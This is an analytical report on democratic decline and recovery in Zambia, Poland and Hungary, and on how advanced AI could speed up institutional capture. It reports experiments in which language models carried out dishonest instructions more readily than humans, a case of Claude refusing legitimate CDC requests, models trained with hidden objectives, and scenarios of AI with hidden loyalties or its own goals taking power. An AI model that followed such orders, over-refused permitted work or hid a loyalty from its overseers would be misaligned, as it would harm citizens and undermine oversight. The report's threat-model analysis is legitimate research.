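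U-turns have become more common. In the 2024 version, 42% of declines before the mid-1990s turned around (66 of 158), compared with 70% since then (32 of 46). But the 70% figure leaves out 40 declines that were still running at the end of 2022. If none of those turned around, the share would drop to 37%. Some surely will, but 70% is probably too high because declines that reverse quickly are the first to count as finished.

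The list also covers more than elected leaders dismantling democracies. More than half of the 98 U-turns started in countries that were already autocracies, and one is Denmark's recovery from German occupation. For declines that began in democracies, V-Dem Institute's *U-turns* reports that since 1994 democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 cases with a known outcome, and that 54% of the countries where it broke down soon restored it.

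In the average U-turn, the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) fell by 0.24 over 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 years and then rose by 0.27 over 3.7 years. Countries therefore took about six years to regain what they had lost in three. Nord and colleagues suggest that recovery is easier after a short-lived coup than after a leader has gradually dismantled institutions, because a suspended parliament can simply meet again. Seven countries improved but ended well below where they started. On average, their declines lasted 5.6 years and their scores recovered to only 0.30, compared with 0.56 at the start.

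Because the EDI leaves out courts, a country can complete a U-turn while its constitutional court is still captured.

Democracies rarely recover after a long decline. According to the V-Dem Institute, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level after declining for more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia. The length of the decline may not be what prevents recovery, since leaders with a firm hold on power stay in office longer and leave more damage to undo.

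### Do recoveries last?

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that U-turn figures make democracies look more resilient than they are. Of the 68 U-turns that brought a country back to roughly its earlier score, 36 began and ended below 0.5 on the EDI, so the country was not a democracy at either point. The paper also checked whether countries that did return to democracy then went five years without their score falling by more than 0.05. Before 1994, about 82% passed this test. Since then only Mali and Malawi have passed it, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

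The paper's percentages don't match its counts. It lists 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, but no whole number out of 19 gives the reported 82%, and two out of 21 is 9.5%, not the reported 10.5%. Five of the 21 finished in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to judge whether they would last. Without those five, two of 16 lasted.

A larger problem is how V-Dem decides that a recovery has ended. It applies its rules for declines in reverse, so a recovery ends only when the score clearly falls or stops rising for five years. A country that keeps improving has no end date, so it can't pass a test that starts when the recovery ends. Many recoveries therefore enter the test just as they falter, which makes the recent failure rate look too high. But the same rules apply to the period before 1994, so they don't explain why recoveries used to last longer.

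The *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord et al.) dropped Ecuador, the Maldives and Tunisia from its list of current U-turns because their scores had started to fall again. Tunisia had qualified only because President Saïed brought back elections after his self-coup, though most parties boycotted them. But Guatemala now scores slightly higher than before its decline, and Mauritius gained 0.286 on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in two years.

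Zambia is a clear example of a recovery that faded. Its democracy began to decline in 2011, and by 2013 V-Dem no longer classed it as a democracy. Under President Edgar Lungu, the authorities jailed the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema on a treason charge. Hichilema won the 2021 election and decriminalized criticism of the president, and by 2022 Zambia counted as a democracy again.

The reforms then stalled while the economy stayed weak. Bianchi and colleagues report that Hichilema's government prevented opposition parties from organizing and passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it. In 2025 V-Dem moved Zambia back to electoral autocracy, though only just below the threshold for democracy. The restored democracy had lasted about three years, yet V-Dem still lists Zambia as a U-turn.

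In Zambia, Hichilema inherited strong powers and had little to gain by giving them up, which was a bigger obstacle than officials loyal to the old government. Bianchi and colleagues think new leaders are commonly reluctant to give up such powers, because the coalitions that defeat an autocratic leader often include politicians who mainly want the job.

### Poland: a majority without enough votes

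Poland's LDI score has risen by 0.228 since 2022, more than in any other current U-turn except Mauritius, but it remains below its 2015 level. Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December 2023 with a majority in parliament, but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda was an ally of PiS, the party Tusk had defeated.

Duda and the Constitutional Tribunal could block reform together. When parliament passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, Duda referred them to the Tribunal, which let its judges rule on a reform that threatened their own seats. Waiting for those judges to leave would take years, because they serve nine-year terms and PiS was still electing new ones in 2022. The presidency remained an obstacle after June 2025, when voters elected another president backed by PiS, Karol Nawrocki. His term runs until 2030, and the next parliamentary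 election is due in 2027.

Tusk's government therefore had to choose between waiting and using methods of doubtful legality. For public television, it chose not to wait. Only the National Media Council, where PiS still held a majority, had the legal power to replace the managers. Six days after the government took office, the culture minister dismissed them anyway, arguing that the state could do so as sole owner of the company. The minister had a reasonable case, since the Tribunal had ruled against PiS's own takeover of these appointments in 2016. But some human rights lawyers who had opposed PiS also had doubts about the method.

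A similar dispute arose over the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, whom the government could dismiss only with Duda's consent. In January 2024 the justice minister declared that Barski's appointment had never been valid, so no dismissal was necessary. A Supreme Court panel later ruled that the appointment was valid. The government rejected that ruling because the panel's judges had been appointed through the system PiS created. From March 2024 the government also stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments, as PiS had done in 2016.

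According to Bianchi and colleagues, a new government that follows every rule leaves its opponents in place for years, while one that breaks rules to remove them weakens respect for the law and sets a precedent for the next government. In Poland this dilemma extends to more than 2,500 judges whom the PiS-era council nominated. Removing them all would cast doubt on every case they had decided, but leaving them in place would let PiS keep much of what it gained.

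Poland's score has probably recovered faster than its institutions. The score rises when a government stops pressuring journalists and judges, even if the laws that allowed the pressure are still in force. If PiS returned to government, many of those laws and many of its appointees would still be in place.

### Hungary: enough votes to change everything

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 with 53.2% of the list vote to 38.6% for Fidesz, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). Fidesz had designed the electoral system to favour the largest party, so Tisza received 141 of the 199 seats. That was eight more than it needed to amend the constitution, a power Tusk did not have in Poland.

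Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. Viktor Orbán's appointees could still have threatened the new government through the budget. The three-member Fiscal Council could veto a budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by the end of March. Parliament removed the council's veto in July as part of the 17th amendment to the constitution. *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz* (Racz, 2026) describes the amendment as ending a situation of dual power.

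The same amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, who left office on 20 July. It also made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, which removed the court's president, Péter Polt, and three other judges on 1 August. Parliament had already voted on 30 June to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created in 2023 to investigate journalists and civil groups for supposed foreign influence.

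The table compares these steps with the original captures. Each duration starts on the day the relevant government took office, and the Polish entries are as of the end of 2025.

| Body | Time to capture | Progress in restoring it | Time since the new government took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's presidency | 69 days | New president in office | 102 days |
| Hungary's Constitutional Court | About 3 years | Four of 15 judges removed | 84 days |
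| Hungary's public media | Under 5 months (regulator) | Managers' terms ended | 49 days |
| Poland's public television | 53 days | Managers replaced, on disputed grounds | 6 days |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | 401 days | Not restored | 2 years |
| Poland's council for nominating judges | 25 months (law passed) | Not restored | 2 years |

The new governments that had the votes or were willing to stretch the law usually acted faster than the governments that had captured the institutions, although replacing Hungary's president took about a month longer. But dismissing people is not enough to restore an institution. In Hungary, four vacancies on a 15-member court are too few to create a new majority. Changing the public broadcaster's managers did not immediately produce trustworthy news either, and the government suspended news broadcasts altogether, as ynet's *נמשך המהפך בהונגריה אחרי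 אורבן* (2026) reported in July. Parliament also can't bring back the journalists and readers of newspapers that closed years ago.

The European Union has responded quickly to the changes. By late November it had released €4.2 billion and lifted the anti-corruption restrictions it imposed in 2022, according to Global Rift. Prosecutors had also opened criminal cases against two former ministers.

### Is Magyar restoring checks or capturing them?

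Hungary's government acted within its formal powers, but it used Orbán's method of changing the constitution to remove particular people. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned before the vote that the plans to remove Sulyok and Polt lacked due process safeguards. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026) accepted that removing some officials was critically important to restoring the rule of law. It therefore wanted the government to follow every procedural rule, so that those officials could not use errors to block the changes, and asked for a longer public consultation. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026), Jaraczewski considers the removals perilous but necessary.

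In August 2026, András Baka succeeded Sulyok as president after parliament cut Sulyok's term short. Baka had also been removed from an office early. He was president of Hungary's Supreme Court until the end of 2011, when Orbán's judicial reforms ended his six-year term (Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026)). The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his rights.

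Some of the changes limit the new government too. According to *The constitutional amendment went through without legal problems* (Racz, 2026), Constitutional Court judges will now elect their own president. A new eight-year limit on serving as prime minister will apply to Magyar, but it also counts past terms, which bars Orbán from returning.

Other changes mainly hurt the opposition. Members of parliament can now serve at most 12 years in total, including past terms, which affects Fidesz's experienced politicians far more than Tisza's newcomers. A new asset recovery office can take over corruption investigations, and its independence will depend on whether it also investigates people close to Tisza. These measures are harder to defend as repairs than Polt's removal, because parliament didn't need them to free a captured body.

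Magyar's government has been in office for only seven months, and V-Dem has not yet published scores for 2026. Hungary's democracy had been declining for about 16 years when Orbán lost, so a full recovery would be an exception to V-Dem's ten-year pattern. The next parliamentary election, due in 2030, will test whether Fidesz can compete fairly under the new rules.

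## How could advanced AI speed capture up or slow it down?

Capturing an institution has always taken many people. Lawyers draft the changes, officials carry them out and police enforce them, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could speed capture by doing much of this work without them, but it could also slow capture by helping the courts, journalists and opposition parties that resist. Claims about both effects are mostly forecasts, because no government yet runs a major institution mainly with AI.

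Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of the dangers. It covers both coups with autonomous weapons and elected leaders gradually removing checks on their power. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as political strategy, persuasion and public administration. It describes such AI as far beyond the systems that existed at the time, but plausible within five or ten years. Models have become much more capable since then.

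Hadshar later told Qureshi, a podcast host, that checks and balances "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" and may not work at AI speeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates the problem by imagining the changes from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

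Fixed schedules hold incumbents back too, however. Faster drafting would not have shortened the PiS government's 13-month wait for control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal.

| Mechanism | Check it would weaken | Observed so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI staff | Officials who refuse, resign or leak | Models following dishonest instructions in experiments | Agencies run by AI that obeys one leader |
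| Cheap surveillance and enforcement | Limits on staff time | AI screening of visa holders' posts | Close monitoring of most citizens |
| Exclusive strategic advice | Opponents' ability to keep up | Companies using new models before release | A leader with far better advice than anyone else |
| Persuasion | Independent judgment of voters, journalists and judges | Chatbots changing political opinions in experiments | Landslides won through AI persuasion |
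| Revenue from AI | The state's need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers | Similar effects in some oil-rich states | Governments that barely need their citizens |
| Turmoil | Limits on emergency powers | Leaders exploiting other crises | A crisis caused by AI that a leader exploits |

### AI staff in place of officials

A leader who wants to turn the state against opponents needs officials who are capable and willing, and such people are scarce. Forethought argues that AI would remove this limit, because a leader could replace officials with systems trained to obey. When US prosecutors resigned rather than drop the case against New York's mayor, they alerted the public. If an obedient AI system had handled the case, there would have been no resignations.

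Forethought doesn't expect this kind of obedience by default, because governments would face strong pressure to build systems that follow the law. But leaders have real authority to give orders, and it is hard to specify what a system should do when the law is in dispute. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders agencies to adopt AI that puts presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it. The danger is greatest in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

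Some evidence suggests that AI refuses improper instructions less often than people do. In experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants could earn more by having a human or AI agent cheat for them. Language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Guardrails reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Still, cheating for small sums in an experiment is very different from helping with an unlawful arrest, and newer models may behave differently.

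Replacing officials with AI would also take time and attract attention. An agency has to buy and test a system, and the law often requires a particular official to make a decision. AI can leave better evidence than a private conversation between a minister and an aide, because a system can record every instruction, but this only helps if someone outside the leader's control can read the records.

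### Surveillance and selective enforcement

Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Suppose a tax agency can audit 20,000 people a year, and a leader wants it to audit 5,000 critics. Those audits would take up a quarter of the agency's capacity, and many auditors would notice. If AI let the agency audit two million people a year, the critics would account for only one in 400 audits. The extra capacity would make selective enforcement easier to carry out and harder to spot.

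AI has already made some kinds of screening practical on a new scale. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to help review tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support of Hamas. Reading all of those accounts without AI would have taken a great deal of staff time.

Mistakes by AI tools don't necessarily stop an incumbent from using them to capture institutions. ProPublica found that an AI tool built to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel had wrongly valued some small contracts at $34 million each. An incumbent who mainly wants to intimidate people may not mind such errors, though the errors can give the people affected grounds to sue.

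Cheaper enforcement could also be fairer, because an agency that can check everyone has less excuse for choosing whom to check. AI could also help a court or newspaper find out whether the government's critics face more audits than other people. But the court or newspaper would need the agency's data, which a captured agency is unlikely to provide.

### Better strategy for whoever has the best AI

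An incumbent could also ask AI how to divide the opposition, find gaps in the constitution or make a change look routine. Human advisers can already help with this, but they can object or leak the plan. The advantage would be greatest if only the incumbent had access to the best systems, because opponents with equally good AI could look for the same gaps.

Forethought gives several reasons why fewer people might have access to the strongest AI models. Rising costs could leave fewer companies able to compete, and once AI does most AI research, the leading company could pull further ahead. A government could also merge the leading projects on national security grounds. Within a project, executives or senior officials could reserve the strongest models for themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress were very fast, a few months could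 be a large lead.

Hadshar expects leaders with such an advantage to rely more on favourable deals and campaigns to discredit their opponents than on robot armies. But Forethought is unsure how much better AI would be than people at political strategy.

The historical record also gives reason for doubt. Better legal advice would have saved little time for the governments that moved against courts within two weeks of having the votes, and it can't turn a minority into a supermajority. It would be more useful to an incumbent looking for a way around a check, as Trump was when he replaced the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down.

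### Persuasion

In another Forethought scenario, a head of state's party wins landslides by using AI to tailor its messages to their audience. An incumbent who could do this reliably would have little to fear from elections.

Hadshar told Qureshi that smaller groups may matter more than the general public, and asked how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse information in 10 or 20 years. She expects information to grow so quickly that they will need AI to filter it. Whoever controls the filter could influence what a judge or an editor notices without threatening either.

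Qureshi objected that people would distrust what AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people have learned to trust much of what they read online. If AI became blatantly unreliable, they might stop using it, which would limit the damage. She is more worried about distortions too mild to drive people away.

In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots changed participants' political opinions. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part. A campaign has to get people's attention first, and its opponents can use the same tools. Fidesz lost Hungary's 2026 election despite its vast media empire, which is another reason for caution about how much AI persuasion could achieve.

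### Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens

Rulers have often granted political rights because they needed something in return. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for the rise of democracy and asks whether they would still apply after large-scale automation.

One explanation for the spread of voting rights is that rulers needed citizens to serve in large armies and pay taxes for wars. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Another is that industry needed educated workers, which gave them more bargaining power. Economic growth also often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less reason to fear that voters would tax them heavily. Rulers would need citizens less if machines did most of the fighting and working. If a few owners controlled those machines, they would also have more to lose from redistribution.

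Forethought makes a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. A government that could tax a few AI companies instead of millions of workers might be in the same position. Citizens could then put less pressure on it by striking or withholding taxes.

The evidence is mixed. According to von Knebel, oil-based economies are more likely to slide into authoritarianism, but experts disagree about whether data and computing power are comparable to oil. Studies also disagree about whether AI will increase inequality. Historical evidence is limited because modern democracy is recent and its successes have many possible causes.

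Democracy today may also not depend on the reasons elites once had for extending the vote. Norway was an established democracy before it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Citizens can still vote out a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as elections are fair.

Hadshar thinks a country like the United States is unlikely to abolish the vote, but that elections could come to matter less. In the scenario she described to Qureshi, party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI, voters pick whoever offers the best benefits, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. This scenario depends on most people having lost their jobs to AI, so it would probably come late in a rapid AI transition.

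### Turmoil and emergency powers

Mass job losses, an arms race or a disaster caused by AI could lead the public to accept emergency powers. Forethought cites research linking such upheaval to coups and democratic backsliding. Legislators and judges may also be less willing to refuse a leader extra powers in a crisis.

Turmoil can also bring governments down, as it did in Sri Lanka in 2022. An incumbent blamed for mass unemployment might lose the next election. If Weyland is right that populists need overwhelming popularity to destroy democracy, an AI boom could be more dangerous than a slump.

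### How AI could strengthen checks

An incumbent with a majority can hide a harmful clause in a long bill, but a legislator with good AI could find it within minutes. A small newspaper could use AI to search thousands of public contracts for payments to the leader's friends. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on tools that check facts, spot contradictions and help people without formal training express their experiences as clear arguments. The overview also warns that AI can spread misinformation and reproduce bias, and it doesn't establish that the tools it describes make governments easier to restrain.

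AI helps checks on government most when they lack time or staff, and less when the people running them won't act or the government ignores them. Faster research would not have made Poland's government publish the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments, and having AI draft questions won't make members of Congress question officials if they don't want to.

Slow adoption of AI by governments could delay the replacement of officials. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance to support top secret US government projects. The same delay would take up half of a three-year transition. But if courts and legislatures adopted AI more slowly than the executive, they would fall further behind it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of AI in government, which could worsen the imbalance if only the executive benefited.

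Competition among AI companies makes it harder for any one company or leader to control the best systems. But it also lets a government replace a company that refuses its requests with one that agrees to them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to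 make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

The department labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the designation reasonable.

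On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government has a serious democratic argument, since voters elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. The appeals court also took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Restrictions can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

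Anthropic says it accepts that the government makes military decisions. It argues that its models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. Judge Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but did not agree that it could punish Anthropic for its criticism.

The dispute shows how weak a contract can be as a safeguard, though it is not evidence that anyone was capturing an institution. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Forethought had correctly argued that governments can't change a supplier's terms on their own, but the government could still punish the supplier and buy from someone else.

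The appeals case also shows how slowly courts can respond. Anthropic filed it on 9 March and asked the judges to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The judges declined in April, citing "an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their decision took 200 days even on an expedited schedule, whereas Judge Lin in California had temporarily blocked the parallel measures within weeks.

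### Safeguards, and who could remove them

A model specification describes how an AI model should behave, and the developer uses it to train the model. Forethought wants specifications to require that models follow the law and refuse to help insert hidden loyalties into other AI systems. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It covers the company's general models but not all of its specialized ones.

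A written rule against helping with a capture doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. Many steps in a capture look like ordinary legal or political work, and the purpose may be visible only across many conversations. Forethought therefore recommends that outside groups test models in a wide range of scenarios, and that companies keep and review records of how people use their models.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law a model should follow. If it follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, they gain too much power. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may accept a loophole nobody foresaw. If it always defers to a court, it may accept the rulings of a captured one. El Salvador's new constitutional judges allowed President Bukele to run again despite a constitutional ban, and a model that always deferred to them would have treated his candidacy as lawful.

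An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. Forethought considers executives at AI companies the most likely source, though a government official could also arrange one. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. An audit's success may therefore depend on how much access the company gives the auditors. A more advanced model could also be better at hiding a loyalty.

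| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Who could remove or bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff that obey unlawful orders | Specifications that require refusal | The developer, or a government that switches supplier |
| Surveillance and selective enforcement | Contract limits and a ban on partisan use | A government that pressures the supplier or changes the law |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits | Executives who restrict access, or a government that keeps the system secret |
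| Dependence on one company | Several independent suppliers | A government that merges AI projects, or a company that gains a large lead |
| Exclusive strategic advice | Equal access for all branches and parties | A company or government that withholds the best models |
| Manipulative AI | Published specifications that require truthful answers | The developer |
| Abuse of emergency powers | A legislature's right to end them | A legislative majority loyal to the leader |

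The last safeguard is an ordinary constitutional one, and it worked in South Korea in 2024. Forethought's list has no specific remedy for a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Having several suppliers also helps less if they all build their products on the same company's model.

Some safeguards only move power from one group to another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for the government to do so. Audits could have the same effect. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power, and a thorough audit would lead to its removal. The Pentagon's original case against Anthropic relied on fear of this kind of hidden control, but Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

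A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but Forethought still expects them to reduce the risk. Some leaders may try to seize more power only if it is easy. Others would have to override companies, legislators or officials who benefit from the rules, which takes time and attracts attention. Leaders also have a reason to agree to limits early, before any of them knows who will be able to abuse AI.

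### Could AI make capture permanent?

Captured institutions have often recovered because a leader lost an election, lost the support of allies or left office under a term limit. Forethought argues that AI could remove a ruler's need for allies. A ruler who had replaced soldiers, officials and workers with obedient AI would no longer have to worry about mutinies or strikes, and could also replace the people who had helped in the takeover.

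Hadshar adds that even very repressive states have had rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. If AI made one state dominant worldwide, that state would no longer face such pressure from rivals. Even if several states remained powerful, their rulers might use AI to enforce permanent agreements to divide resources among themselves.

These forecasts are about an extreme outcome that would take more than capturing a court or a broadcaster. AI would have to run the economy and the armed forces reliably with almost no human help, and the ruler would have to control the AI and the factories that keep it running. A ruler who relied on AI with hidden loyalties or goals of its own could lose power to whoever built it, or to the AI itself. Rulers also age and die, though AI might be able to keep pursuing their aims. Hadshar says it isn't clear that it will ever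 be technically possible for AI to enforce permanent agreements.

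## How much could be captured within a few years of rapid AI progress?

An incumbent with a secure majority could capture a constitutional court or a public broadcaster within three years even without AI. A civil service would probably take longer unless AI did much of the work. But most democracies do not face such an attempt at any given time. Under the assumptions below, a democracy that is not already declining has about a 2% chance of a capture both starting and finishing within a given three years, even if AI does the work ten times faster.

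These figures are rough. The counts of past declines come from published data, but the formula for how long a capture takes and all of its inputs are assumptions made for this estimate. Readers who disagree with an input can replace it and recalculate.

### The chance that a decline begins

The V-Dem Institute counts 64 declines that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023, or 2.1 a year. If there were about 90 democracies at any time, each had roughly a 2.4% chance of starting to decline in a given year. At that rate, a democracy has a 7% chance of starting to decline within three years (1 − 0.976³) and an 11% chance within five.

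Ninety is probably too high a count of the democracies at risk of starting to decline. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic*, which uses V-Dem's classification, gives a peak of 95 democracies in 2016 and 91 in 2023. But the analysis website Re: Russia found only 62 in V-Dem's data for the early 1990s. The count should also exclude democracies that are already declining. According to Nord and colleagues, 13 of the world's 87 democracies were already declining at the end of 2025, which left 74 at risk.

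The count of 64 is probably too low, because V-Dem adds a decline only once it becomes large enough, then dates it from when it began. Its 2026 data added five declines that had begun by 2023 in democracies: Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. With 69 declines and 75 democracies at risk, the chance would be 3.1% a year, 9% over three years and 14% over five. A full recount would also drop any older declines that no longer meet the threshold, so the calculations below keep the lower figure of 2.4% a year.

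Either rate is only a rough guide to capture by elected leaders, because the 64 declines include military coups and leave out attempts that failed early. The declines are also unevenly spread. More than half of all democracies, including Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, have had none since 1994, while some countries have had more than one.

### Why the average is a poor guide to the leading AI countries

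Only a few countries have companies at the frontier of AI, and the average is a poor guide to them. V-Dem records a decline in the United States from 2024 onwards, so the chance of one beginning there is no longer the relevant figure. China is a closed autocracy whose courts already answer to its rulers, so they have few independent checks to capture, though AI could help them tighten their control. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is also on V-Dem's list of declining countries, mainly because of lower ratings for freedom of expression and the media.

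Before the current decline, researchers disagreed widely about the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) used data going back to the 19th century and found that democracies were much less likely to break down if they were rich, were growing fast or had a long history of democracy. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the paper's model put the annual risk in the United States at less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Experts surveyed in The Monkey Cage's *A new expert survey finds warning signs for the state of American democracy* (2017) gave an average estimate of 11% over four years, or about 2.9% a year, which is almost 90 times as high.

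The model's figure is less reassuring than it looks. Months before German democracy collapsed, the model's estimate of the risk of collapse within a year was less than 3%, even though that was 78 times the American level. This doesn't prove the model wrong, because unlikely events happen, but the model leaves out much of what made Germany's situation in 1932 so dangerous, such as the strength of the Nazi party.

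A democracy can also decline without breaking down. In January 2025 the V-Dem Institute listed the United States among countries that had recently stopped a decline before democracy broke down. A year later, V-Dem's new data showed another decline under way there. Wealth and a long democratic history may protect a country from becoming an autocracy without protecting its courts and watchdogs from attack.

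### How long might the transition last?

The newest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

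Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of all these dates.

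The forecasts have been unstable. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved the median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported little further change. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

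Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

These forecasts are about when AI will be able to do the work, but the length of the transition matters more here. *AI 2027* described a one-year progression from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the transition would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. A later update raised the figure to 75%, which would shorten the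 transition to 16 months. Slower growth in computing power could lengthen it again.

Governments and companies would then need time to put the systems to use. The calculations below therefore assume a three-year transition, with 18 months and five years as alternatives.

### Which steps can AI shorten?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of a delay that would remain even if AI sped up research. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. The meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because of this rule.

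Capturing an institution involves similar delays. Some steps are labour-limited, which means that they wait for skilled work such as drafting laws or training new officials. Calendar-limited steps wait for a fixed date, such as the end of a judge's term. Consent-limited steps wait for other people's votes or obedience. If the steps happen one after another, the total time is

T = L/s + C + K

where L, C and K are the years that the labour-limited, calendar-limited and consent-limited steps take today, and s is how many times faster AI does the work.

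Suppose L is two years and C and K are one year each, so the capture takes four years without AI. If AI does the work ten times faster, L falls to 0.2 years and the total falls to 2.2 years. C and K stay the same because AI does not bring forward events such as the end of a judge's term. Dividing all four years by ten would give 0.4 years, which is far too short. Even if AI did the work instantly, the capture would still take two years.

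AI companies seem to face a similar limit. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and they stress that this takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also has to wait for computing power and experiments.

### A court, a civil service and a public broadcaster

The table applies the formula to three institutions. The values of L, C and K are assumptions, though past cases suggest their rough size. The last two columns assume a tenfold speed-up.

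| Institution | L (months) | C (months) | K (months) | Total without AI | Total with AI | Total with AI if nobody's consent is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional court | 2 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| Civil service | 36 | 6 | 12 | 54 | 21.6 | 9.6 |
| Public broadcaster | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The inputs for the court are for a government with a simple majority that has to wait for a vacancy, as Poland's did. AI saves less than two months, because drafting laws was never the main obstacle. A government with a supermajority that is willing to dismiss judges, as in El Salvador, can act in a day with or without AI.

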